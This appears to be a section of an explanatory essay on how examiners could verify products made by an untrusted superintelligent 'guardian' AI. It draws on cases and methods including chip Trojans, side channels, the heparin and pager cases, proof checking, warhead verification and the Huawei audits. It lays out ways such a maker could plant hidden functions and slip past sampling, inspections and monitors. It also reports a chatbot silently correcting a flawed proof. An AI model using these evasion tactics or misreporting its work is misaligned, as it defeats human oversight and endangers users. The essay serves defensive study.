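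The researchers propose that designers leave out the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs and build the same circuits from other cells. For the 28 nanometer processor, this made the chip 0.013 percent larger and 0.047 percent slower, and increased its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker can still insert one of the nine excluded cells, but it will now look different from any cell it could replace. The researchers also want foundries to design libraries in which no two cell types share a pattern.

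Only the designer can take this precaution, and it protects only against an attacker who replaces one library cell with another. A dishonest foundry could instead change the doping, the trace impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, without moving anything visible in the usual pictures. Special microscope techniques can reveal doping, but using them on a whole chip would be expensive. Dorschel and colleagues write that if the attacker is "essentially unrestricted", then "no practical defenses are feasible". They also assume that the design contained nothing malicious when it left the designer.

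### Leaving no room for a Trojan

Designers might hope to prevent tampering by leaving no room for it. A Trojan made of extra circuits needs empty space on the chip and free paths for its wires, and some researchers had claimed that nobody could add one to a chip that was full enough. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues tested this claim in a contest lasting several months, reported in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025). Four competing blue teams, with 23 chip designers in total, protected the layouts of six encryption circuits at 7 nanometers. A red team of three specialists then tried to insert 36 different Trojans. The teams worked only on computer layouts and did not manufacture any chips.

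The blue teams shrank the layouts, filled gaps with useful circuits and rearranged cells to break up the remaining space, mostly without making the chips worse. The red team's most aggressive method still got every Trojan into every protected layout. But most of the resulting designs broke manufacturing rules or ran too slowly to work properly, and a foundry would probably reject the ones that broke the rules.

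The number of Trojans inserted without causing layout violations is therefore the better measure. The red team attacked the layouts of the three best blue teams with all 36 Trojans, making 108 attempts. With its methods from the contest, only one attempt produced a layout with no violations. After the contest, the red team improved its automated methods and raised that number to 18, with each attempt taking only tens of minutes. Nine of the 18 were in the winning blue team's layouts, one of which had no gaps left that the organizers had counted as large enough to exploit.

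A saboteur needs only one Trojan that fits, and could correct small violations by hand. The blue teams made inserting one usefully harder, but a designer would still have to inspect the finished chips. Knechtel and colleagues note that inspection also becomes more difficult with each new chip generation. Their contest didn't test inspection on real chips, and the red team made no effort to hide its Trojans from testers.

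### Measuring power use and emissions

Looking for Trojans under a microscope takes so long that most chips go into products without it. Engineers can instead measure a side channel, a physical effect of a chip's activity other than its intended output. Transistors draw current whenever they switch, so two chips that compute the same answer in different ways use power slightly differently from moment to moment. A small sensor in the supply line can record the power use, and a probe held close to the chip can pick up the radio waves that the changing currents give off. Both methods leave the chip intact, so a buyer could test every unit.

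Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, tried this on a microcontroller, a small processor of the kind that might manage a drone's motors and battery. They recorded its power use while it encrypted data with clean software, trained a neural network on 1,600 of the recordings, and used it to score new recordings by how unusual they looked. They then loaded software with four hidden changes. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of clean recordings, the network flagged 93 percent of recordings from the altered software.

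They also tested each change separately. The network flagged every recording of a program with a rare trigger and nearly all recordings of a program with an added delay, but only 53 percent of recordings of a program that flipped one bit of the encrypted result. It flagged none of the 1,000 recordings of a program with a secret command that gave away stored data, because nobody sent the command during the measurements. The researchers had included this program as a control, to show that the method covers only code that runs during the test.

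That last result is odd, however, because a network that detected no difference should have flagged about 50 of the 1,000 recordings at the looser setting, where the alarm went off for 5 percent of clean recordings. It again flagged none, which suggests that these recordings differed from the clean ones in some unplanned way. Similar accidental differences could have made the other changes easier to detect. All the recordings also came from one chip in one session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network could distinguish an altered chip from a clean one that happens to use slightly more power.

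A dormant circuit is harder to detect than altered software. It switches very little, and its effect on the power supply can be hidden by the normal differences between chips. Knechtel and colleagues point out that these differences, and measurement noise, are a bigger problem in chips with smaller features.

Thummala and colleagues need no cooperation from the manufacturer, but they need recordings from chips already established to be clean. Mahsa Tahghigh and Hassan Salmani of Howard University have tried to work without such a reference. Their method looks for Trojans that are always active, such as a circuit that constantly leaks an encryption key through its emissions.

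They record the emissions of a circuit while it encrypts data over and over. They divide each recording into short windows of time, measure how strong each frequency is in each window, and repeat the analysis with longer windows. A normal encryption circuit goes through phases of work, so the short and long windows should give different results. A circuit that is always on adds a steady signal, which should make the results more alike. To measure this, a program sorts the data from each window length into clusters and counts the clusters.

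In *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) found that the number of clusters for a clean encryption circuit fell as the windows got longer. When the same circuit had a Trojan that leaked its key, the number was lower and steadier, at about three for the middle window lengths. In *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) tested that kind of Trojan again, along with one that only burns power, and allowed at most ten clusters. The clean circuit rarely reached that limit, while the circuit with the key-leaking Trojan reached it often at every window length.

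The same kind of leak therefore produced unusually few clusters in one experiment and unusually many in the other. It was steady in both, as the researchers had predicted, but an examiner would want to know why the number of clusters moved in opposite directions before relying on it. The researchers also had a clean version of the circuit for comparison. An examiner with only a suspect chip would have to judge whether its clusters are too steady without knowing how steady a clean chip's are. The method also doesn't help against a Trojan that stays dormant until triggered, because it adds almost nothing to the emissions before then.

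### When only the maker knows the design

Knechtel and colleagues point out that a company that distrusts its foundry can't assume any particular finished chip is free of tampering, since the foundry made them all. The company's trusted reference is the design file, which it wrote itself.

A guardian would be both the designer and the foundry, so the examiner would have no design file, clean specimen or recordings of a clean product. If the guardian released a file, the examiner could confirm that the battery matches it, but a function that the guardian had planned from the start would be in both. The file would help only someone who could work out from it what every part does. Examiners who see a design in confidence might have that chance.

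Without a file, the examiner can compare the batteries with one another. If 49 of 50 have six layers and one has seven, something happened to that one. The new chip inspection software works in a similar way, using 50 examples of a cell to work out what the cell should look like. Electronics buyers screen for counterfeits by measuring the electrical properties of many chips and setting aside those that lie far from the rest. Such comparisons are good at catching a thief who refills some of the cases, a worker who tampers with a few, or a maker who targets particular customers. They miss an igniter that the maker puts in every battery, because then no battery differs from the others.

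The examiner could also take a part out and see whether the battery still works. If the battery stores as much energy and charges as fast without a certain layer, that layer doesn't contribute to the advertised performance, and the examiner can ask what it is for. This test needs no trusted reference and little theory. But many legitimate parts, such as fuses, also seem to do nothing until something goes wrong. A clever maker could also add a hidden function to a part the battery needs, so that removing the part would ruin the battery. The examiner would be unlikely to notice the hidden function in a product whose physics nobody understands.

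### The heparin contamination

Comparison can fail even when a good reference exists. Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract from pig intestines. Dialysis patients receive it to keep their blood from clotting in the machine. In November 2007, American dialysis patients began to have reactions that looked like allergies. Within half an hour of a dose, their blood pressure dropped and they felt sick and short of breath.

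The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began investigating in early 2008. Most of the patients had received heparin from Baxter Healthcare, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012), and investigators found that the drug contained a toxic synthetic substance, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Somebody had added it during manufacture in China. Baxter recalled its remaining stock at the end of February. Other manufacturers' heparin was also contaminated, and screening found the substance in at least 12 countries. It had killed dozens of people in the United States and Germany, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers unravel heparin death mystery* (2008).

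Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate cost nearly 100 times less to make than heparin, so the motive for using it was probably money. The standard potency test measured how much a sample slowed clotting, and oversulfated chondroitin sulfate slows clotting too. It also passed the other routine tests because its molecules are so similar to heparin's. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, nobody has identified or punished the people responsible.

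Regulators and manufacturers had plenty of genuine heparin for comparison, but they couldn't detect the contaminant by comparing properties that both substances shared. Once chemists suspected an extra substance, they used methods that reveal molecular structure, such as nuclear magnetic resonance, and found a signal that pure heparin doesn't produce. In March 2008, the FDA published methods for finding the contaminant and urged manufacturers and regulators everywhere to use them.

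Chemists could run the same instruments on a guardian's drug and find every substance in the pill down to very small amounts, but they could not tell from the results which ones belonged there. Heparin had a well-known structure that made a foreign signal stand out, while the only specimens of the new drug would come from the guardian. Chemists could separate the substances and test each one in animals and people, which might show that one of them does nothing useful.

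### The pagers in Lebanon

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at about the same time. Some of the group's handheld radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Israel had arranged for Hezbollah to buy pagers with explosives inside, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged two months later that he had approved the operation. Hezbollah had been switching to pagers partly because it feared that Israel could track its members' phones.

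Reuters reported in October 2024 that the explosives were inside the pagers' battery packs, and that Hezbollah had tested some of the pagers in airport scanners without setting off an alarm. The pagers also worked, receiving messages for months. Some users noticed that the batteries ran down sooner than expected, but this doesn't seem to have caused much concern.

The buyers could have compared the pagers' battery packs with ordinary batteries from other companies, which the attackers could not influence. Comparing the pagers with one another would not have helped, because all the packs contained the same explosive. A pack with something else inside it stores less energy for its weight than a normal pack, and a scale and a meter can show the difference. The pagers' short battery life was a hint of this, but someone would have had to think it was reason enough to cut a pack open.

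The guardian's battery would be harder to judge because there is no ordinary version to compare it with. It would hold 120 watt-hours in 150 grams, or about 2,900 joules per gram. TNT releases about 4,200 joules per gram. An examiner could open the case, find no explosive and still have a device that holds as much energy as 100 grams of TNT. The danger depends on whether anything can make the battery release that energy all at once. To find out, the examiner would have to understand how the battery works or try to trigger the release.

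### How many units to open

Opening a battery usually ruins it, so the examiner has to open a sample and make a judgment about the rest. The rule of three applies again, with tainted units in place of deaths. If 1 percent of the units are tainted and the examiner opens n of them at random, a 95 percent chance of catching at least one requires

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

and the examiner has to open 299.

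| Share of units that are tainted | Units to open for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

These numbers hold only if the examiner always recognizes a tainted unit once it is open. No sample is large enough if the examiner mistakes an unfamiliar part for a normal one.

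Thummala and colleagues put the time for a thorough laboratory examination at days to weeks per device. At a week per chip, a laboratory working on one chip at a time would need almost six years to examine even 299.

A quick measurement of every unit can reduce the number an examiner needs to open. Suppose ten chips in a shipment of 100,000 microcontrollers are tainted. An examiner choosing chips at random would need to open about 26,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding one of the ten. If the power measurement works as well across many chips as it did on one, it will flag nine of the ten tainted chips and about 1,000 clean ones, and the examiner will need to open fewer than 300 of those flagged for the same chance. It is far from certain that the measurement would work that well across many chips. It would also have to react to the particular taint, and a dormant circuit might not affect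 it.

Sampling is easiest when the whole production run is tainted. A foundry prints all the chips of one design from the same set of masks, so a change to the masks ends up in every chip, and the examiner needs to open only one or two. The whole run of pagers was tainted too. The examiner then has to recognize the tainted part without a clean unit for comparison. If the maker chooses to taint only a few units, the clean ones provide the comparison, but the examiner has to find a tainted one to open.

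A maker who wants to harm one person can make a single tainted unit. If it is among 100 million others and the examiner opens three million, the chance of finding it is 3 percent. The examiner would have to open 95 million to have a 95 percent chance. A maker who fills orders directly can avoid even the small risk by sending the tainted unit straight to its target, so that it never enters the stock the examiner samples.

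Buyers can make this kind of attack harder by hiding who will get which unit. An important person's office could buy the battery from a randomly chosen shop, or a government could pool its deliveries and hand them out by lottery. A maker who couldn't predict where a unit would end up would have to taint a large share of them to reach the target, so sampling would work again. This defense fails if the product can recognize its user, for instance by voice or location, because the maker could then put the hidden function in every unit and have it harm only one person. An examiner would find the part in any unit but would still have to work out what it was for.

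## Getting assurance from the maker without learning the secret

An examiner who opens a battery and finds a part with no obvious purpose can ask the maker what it is for. An honest maker with a dangerous secret might refuse to answer. A maker who planted an igniter might also refuse, or might give a plausible false explanation. The maker's help is therefore useful only if the examiner would probably catch a lie, or if someone else can vouch for the answer.

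### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Suppose a guardian multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. The school method takes a trillion multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check the answer. The examiner picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second table and then by the first, and compares the result with the same column multiplied by the guardian's answer. Each check takes 300 million multiplications. If the answer is wrong anywhere, at least half of all such columns produce a mismatch, so an examiner who tries 20 random columns will miss an error at most one time in a million.

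Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker takes a program and one input, and may also run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker must almost always pass it. If the program's answer to the given input is wrong, the checker must almost always raise an alarm, whatever the program does on other inputs.

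One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks of dots joined by lines are the same except for the names of the dots. If it answers yes, the checker can make it produce the renaming and verify it. A no is harder to confirm because there is no renaming to check. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, renames its dots at random and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the two networks differ, a correct program's answer always matches the coin toss. If they are the same, the renamed copy gives no clue to which network was picked, so the program's answer fails to match the toss half the time. A false no passes 20 rounds of this test about one time in a million.

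The examiner has to trust only the coin and some simple arithmetic, because even a far more intelligent maker is no better at guessing a secret coin toss. But the check covers only one answer to one question, and only some kinds of question allow it. It cannot show, for example, that a battery that works now won't burn on its 500th charge.

### Programs that come with a proof

A user who installs a program wants to know what it might do. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that the program's maker should have to prove this, and Necula described the general method in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Necula and Lee tried it on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages a computer passes on. These filters run in the core of the operating system, where a bad one could crash the machine or read anything on it.

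The user first publishes a safety policy, for example that a filter may read only the message it is given and write only to a small scratch area. The maker sends the filter with a proof attached. The user's software scans the filter and works out a logical statement that, if true, guarantees that the filter obeys the policy. A small program then checks that the proof establishes this statement. Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it took a few milliseconds in the experiments. If someone alters the filter in transit, the user rejects it unless the proof still holds for the altered version, in which case that version also obeys the policy.

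The user has to trust the scanner, the checker and the processor, but not the maker. The policy also has to mention everything that matters, because a filter that secretly discarded every message from one address would obey the policy above. And the user receives the whole program, so the method doesn't keep a design secret.

### OpenAI's mathematics

Mathematicians can now check proofs in much the same way. Lean is a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, regardless of who wrote it or why. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results that one of its models had found, with a Lean proof for each. Someone checking them has to read twelve formal statements instead of a 249-page document (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026).

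In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the release included Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that only about 42 percent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean.

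OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that all three were among the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Three withdrawals are too few to measure how much Lean helps, but Lean would have rejected an argument that depends on a wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the proofs without a Lean version.

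A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof it was translated from is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's chatbot a false proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this proof in Lean, the chatbot corrected the error without saying so and returned a valid proof.

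Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while its closest counterpart in the Lean code needs five, because the code adds up a different series. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two separate proofs.

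The mismatch hardly matters to an examiner who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to one who wants to learn from the explanation. A guardian could supply a product with both a sound certificate and a misleading account of how it works, and the certificate would still pass the check.

### The objection from undecidability

Some computer scientists think that no amount of checking could settle whether a powerful AI is safe. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) offer a proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They assume there is a procedure, Harm, that can always work out in finite time whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T finishes, so Harm would reveal, for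 every T and I, whether T ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is correct that no universal checker can exist, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. Anyone can show, for example, that a program that adds two numbers and stops is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that Turing's theorem leaves many programs predictable. Under Necula's arrangement, the maker has to find the proof, and the user rejects any program that arrives without one. Because of undecidability, the user will sometimes reject a harmless program that nobody could prove harmless. Most people would accept that for a product they had reason to fear.

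The article answers that formal proofs work only for restricted kinds of program, whereas a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input. That may be a good reason to doubt that anyone will prove the guardian itself safe, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone can prove its products safe. The software that controls a battery's charging can be short, with a fixed amount of memory and no need to run other programs, and an examiner can refuse to buy anything more complicated.

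In practice, the harder problem may be writing down what counts as harm in a form a computer can use, which the theorem assumes has already been done.

### Whether a proof can cover a battery

Unlike a proof about software, which describes the software itself, a proof about a battery describes a mathematical model of it, so the examiner has to judge how well the model fits the battery.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro are optimistic about this. However intelligent a system becomes, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood", so it would not matter that it was more intelligent than the people checking it. They also claim that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to require an inscrutable AI to prove that its recommended actions are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues,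 divides the work into a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Above some level of risk, the developer would have to supply the evidence.

A correct proof that a program is safe can fail to protect anyone if it relies on an incomplete model of the hardware. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can change the contents of the next row through electrical interference. They found the fault in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program could therefore stay inside its own memory, as proved, and still alter another program's data, because the proof relied on a model of memory that left out the interference. A year later, researchers at Google used the effect to take control of a computer.

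Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) argues that such gaps are normal because physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and even with one, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees. The gap is very large for a drug or a vaccine. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR AI, compares what such proofs would require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and mentions that scientists don't know what a large share of human RNA does.

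*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by Roman Yampolskiy, quotes Goertzel's remark that a proof of safety could lose its relevance the next time physicists revise their theories. A guardian's battery may depend on physics that people haven't discovered, so the examiner's model of it would already be out of date. The guardian could supply a better model, and laboratories could test its predictions, but that model might well be the dangerous secret.

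Progress since 2023 has mostly concerned software. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a neural network that had learned to add. An automatic procedure turned what the network had learned into an ordinary program, and a proof then showed that the program adds any two numbers correctly. He proposed banning the most general AI systems unless their makers can give a numerical bound on the risk. Drug companies must already meet this standard, which is lower than proof, and they do so with trials. Chip designers already combine proofs and tests. They prove small circuits correct, including a division circuit whose proof took 7.5 hours of computing, and test the larger design on random inputs.

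An examiner of the guardian's battery could likewise ask for a proof about its charging software and rely on trials for its chemistry.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

The proofs described so far show the examiner the whole program. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers soon showed that, assuming secure encryption exists, any statement with a proof short enough to check also has a zero-knowledge proof. A guardian could therefore publish a code that commits it to one design without revealing the design, and then prove that this design contains no radio. The examiner would still not know whether the battery they were examining was built to that design.

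In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston found a way to give a zero-knowledge proof about a physical object, in this case a warhead. If a country agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors need to know that it isn't handing over dummies, but the country won't let them learn how its warheads work. Their protocol shows that each warhead is the same as a template, which is a warhead the inspectors already accept as genuine.

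The inspectors fire a beam of neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors behind it. Ordinarily the counts would form an image of the inside, much like an X-ray. To hide this image, the host country secretly loads each detector with counts in advance. Suppose a detector would record 5,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, and 1,800 with a genuine warhead in the beam. The host preloads 3,200. If the warhead is genuine, this detector and every other one end up at about 5,000, whatever the design, and the inspectors see a flat, empty image. If a dummy lets 2,100 neutrons through at that spot, the total is 5,300, which exceeds the expected number by more than four times the normal random variation of about 71.

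The host could try to preload the detectors to suit the dummy, so it must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors toss a coin to decide which set is used on the template and which on the warhead under test. A host who has matched one set to the template and the other to a dummy gets caught whenever the coin swaps them. After ten rounds, such a host has one chance in 1,024 of escaping detection.

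An inspector could also learn something from the random variation in the total. If the host preloaded exactly 3,200 counts, the total would vary by only about 42, the variation expected from 1,800 neutrons, and an inspector who repeated the measurement could work back to the secret number. The host therefore lets the preloaded number vary at random too, so that the total varies as much as it would with an empty beam.

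Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested the idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using arrangements of two-inch steel and aluminum cubes instead of a warhead, and published the results in 2016. Their detectors were tubes of gel filled with tiny liquid droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, which avoids electronics that one side might tamper with. In this experiment, where no one was trying to cheat, the image came out flat when an arrangement matched the reference and showed a difference when the researchers changed the cubes.

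The test works only if the template is a real warhead, because two dummies of the same design would pass. Inspectors might choose the template at random from the warheads on active-duty missiles, since a country that kept dummies on its missiles would be giving up its own defense. They would then guard it jointly with the host. The examiner of a guardian's battery has no equivalent way to get a trusted template, for the reasons given in "Opening the product and comparing it with a trusted reference". Even a battery taken from the guardian's own machines could contain a hidden function that waits for a signal, because such a function would do the guardian no harm.

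The method could still be very useful for the more modest task of comparing batteries from shops with the specimens that passed the trials. An examiner could do this without opening them or learning the design. That would make it much harder for the guardian to send a special unit to one person. The comparison would catch only differences that neutrons reveal, so detecting a change in the charging software would need another test.

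### Huawei's examiners in Banbury

The maker can also show the secret to a few people whom both sides accept. The best-documented example is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England. British telephone companies were buying equipment from Huawei, and the government feared that the Chinese state might use it for spying or sabotage. Huawei opened and funded the centre in 2010. Its staff held British security clearances and examined Huawei's equipment and source code. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, guided the work. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre each year, and outside auditors checked that Huawei's headquarters wasn't controlling the centre's work.

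The equipment Huawei shipped runs machine code, an almost unreadable translation of the source code made by a program called a compiler. An examiner who finds nothing wrong in the source has learned about the product only if the shipped code came from that source. In principle, the examiner can easily test this by compiling the source with the same tools and checking that the result is identical, bit for bit, to what customers received.

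The centre spent years trying to do this, but Huawei's process for building its software was so complicated and inconsistent that the examiners couldn't generally match the shipped code to the source they had read. In 2018 the oversight board reported that it could give "only limited assurance" that Huawei's equipment didn't threaten national security, and in 2019 it repeated that judgment about long-term risks. The 2019 report also described careless engineering more broadly. For example, the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and some were old enough to have well-known weaknesses.

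The National Cyber Security Centre said it didn't believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state, but anyone who finds a security flaw can exploit it, whether or not it was deliberate. In 2020 the government decided to ban new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and to have any already installed removed by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip supply, and the examiners didn't expect to be able to vouch for the new chips.

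The arrangement produced a great deal of information that customers would not otherwise have had, and as far as anyone has reported, the examiners kept Huawei's secrets. Its weakness was that a few dozen people had to understand a huge body of software that kept changing. Public trust also depended on those people being honest and independent of Huawei, which paid them.

A guardian's examiners would have a more dangerous secret to keep. If each had a 1 percent chance of leaking it in any year, a group of 40 would have a 98 percent chance of at least one leak within ten years, and a group of five about 40 percent. Vetting helps, but it didn't stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, from passing the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. A small group is less likely to leak the secret, but it also finds fewer problems and persuades fewer outsiders.

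OpenAI has recently tried the same thing with a very small group. In October 2026 it announced that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. In the meantime, mathematicians outside the committee cannot judge the claim.

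### Revealing designs at random

A guardian might agree to publish a few of its designs if it could keep the rest secret. For every design, it would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that no other file will match in practice, so that it couldn't substitute a harmless design later. A public lottery would then choose which designs the guardian must reveal in full.

Suppose the lottery gives each design a 10 percent chance of disclosure, and examiners who see a design have a 50 percent chance of spotting a planted function. Each product with a planted function then has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent chance of giving the maker away. If the maker has planted functions in 20 products, the chance that none of them comes to light is

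(1 − 0.1 × 0.5)²⁰ = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

| Products with a planted function | Maker escapes if 10 percent are disclosed | If 30 percent are disclosed | If all are disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent | 85 percent | 50 percent |
| 5 | 77 percent | 44 percent | 3 percent |
| 20 | 36 percent | 4 percent | one in a million |

The lottery is good at catching a maker who routinely plants hidden functions, but it will almost certainly miss one who does so only once, in the product that matters most.

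The numbers are also too favorable because they assume that each disclosed design gives examiners an independent chance to spot a planted function. A guardian might use the same trick every time, in which case examiners would be able to recognize either all of the planted functions or none. If these two cases are equally likely, the maker with 20 planted products escapes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 56 percent of the time.

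Game theorists have studied how to use a limited number of inspections since the early 1960s, when governments were negotiating over how many to allow under a ban on nuclear tests. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analyzed the problem in 1962. In its smallest version, the maker sends two shipments and may taint one, while the inspector can open only one. The maker scores one point if a tainted shipment gets through, minus one if it is caught, and zero for staying honest. If the inspector always opens the first shipment, the maker can safely taint the second. If the inspector opens the first with probability p, the maker averages 1 − 2p points by tainting it. Waiting averages p points, because the maker then taints the second shipment only if the inspector has already used the inspection. The inspector does best at p = 1/3, where the two averages are equal, but the maker still gains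 a third of a point on average.

The maker gains by waiting until the inspection has been used up. An agreement to disclose, say, ten designs over the guardian's lifetime would have the same defect. A separate lottery for each product avoids it. The odds need not be secret. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector who can commit to a random policy and announce it does at least as well as one who keeps the policy secret.

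Announcing the odds of disclosure can also deter a maker from planting a hidden function. If the maker gains b from the function and loses c if caught, the chance of being caught must be above b/(b + c) to deter it. At a 5 percent chance, the loss has to be more than 19 times the gain. Examiners miss half of what they see, so the chance of disclosure must be twice the required chance of being caught. Products that could do more damage should therefore face higher odds of disclosure. If the maker would lose 100 if caught, a 10 percent chance of disclosure is enough for a tainted battery worth 5 to it, but a tainted vaccine worth 50 needs about 67 percent. If the gain is larger than the loss, even certain disclosure isn't enough. A guardian would be in that position if it expected one product to put it beyond anyone's power to punish.

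### A second maker

Someone who distrusts one maker can have another make the same thing, then compare the results. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed why this might be necessary in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a compiler with two planted functions. When it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it added a secret password of his own. When it compiled a new version of the compiler itself, it added both functions again. Thompson could then delete the functions from the compiler's source code, so that nobody could find them by reading it, and every later compiler built with the tainted one would still have them.

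This is an extreme form of the gap that defeated Huawei's examiners, because compiling the source with the same tools would give a perfect match. In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a way to detect the attack, called diverse double-compiling. It uses the suspect compiler (A), its source code (S) and a second compiler from an unrelated maker (T).

1. Compile S with T. The result, X, is a new compiler that should do the same job as A. Its machine code is different, because T translates differently.
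2. Compile S again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A matches S, X and A follow the same instructions, so they must produce the same output when given S. A produces a copy of itself, so Y should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's functions, X and Y won't, so the comparison fails. Wheeler first tried this on a small C compiler, then on the widely used GNU compiler. T can be slow or have bugs, as long as it compiles S correctly and doesn't contain the same attack. The comparison shows only that A matches S, so somebody still has to read S.

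The second maker also needs to be independent in practice, which working separately doesn't guarantee. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of a million inputs, roughly ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The students had made similar mistakes, such as comparing two angles by their cosines, which loses accuracy.

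AI examiners could read a secret design and report only whether it passed, which would leak almost nothing, and their operators could then erase them. Drexler's proposal to have one AI system check another's work would fit this well. But AI models seem to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

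Suppose each AI examiner misses half of all planted functions. If their misses were independent, three examiners would all miss a given function an eighth of the time, and ten examiners about once in a thousand. Now suppose instead that no examiner can recognize a quarter of planted functions, and that each independently misses a third of the rest, so that each still misses half overall. Three examiners would then all miss about 28 percent, and adding more examiners could not bring that below 25 percent.

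A guardian could make this worse by learning what the examiners overlook. If it helped build them, their agreement would provide no assurance. Examiners that people built without its help might not understand its designs. Whether an AI examiner is trying to report honestly is a separate question about its goals.

People can check some of what an AI examiner reports. If it says that a certain pattern of pulses sets the battery on fire, a laboratory can send the pulses and watch, but nobody can test a claim that there is nothing to find in the same way. It would therefore make sense to reward AI examiners for finding planted functions that a laboratory can confirm, and to slip a few known ones into the designs they read. The share they find gives an estimate of how often they miss functions planted by people, though those planted by a guardian may be harder to spot.

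## Deciding on release and watching the product in use

After the trials, inspections and disclosures, the examiner still won't be certain that the product is safe, but has to decide what to do with it. Besides approving or rejecting products, the examiner can sort them by the kind of harm they might do, release some to a few people at a time, write down in advance what would halt a release, monitor users, and withdraw a product if something goes wrong.

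### A pill, a battery and a vaccine that spreads

How much a gradual release protects people depends on whether anyone would notice the harm, whether anyone could stop it, and whether it would spread beyond the person or unit where it began.

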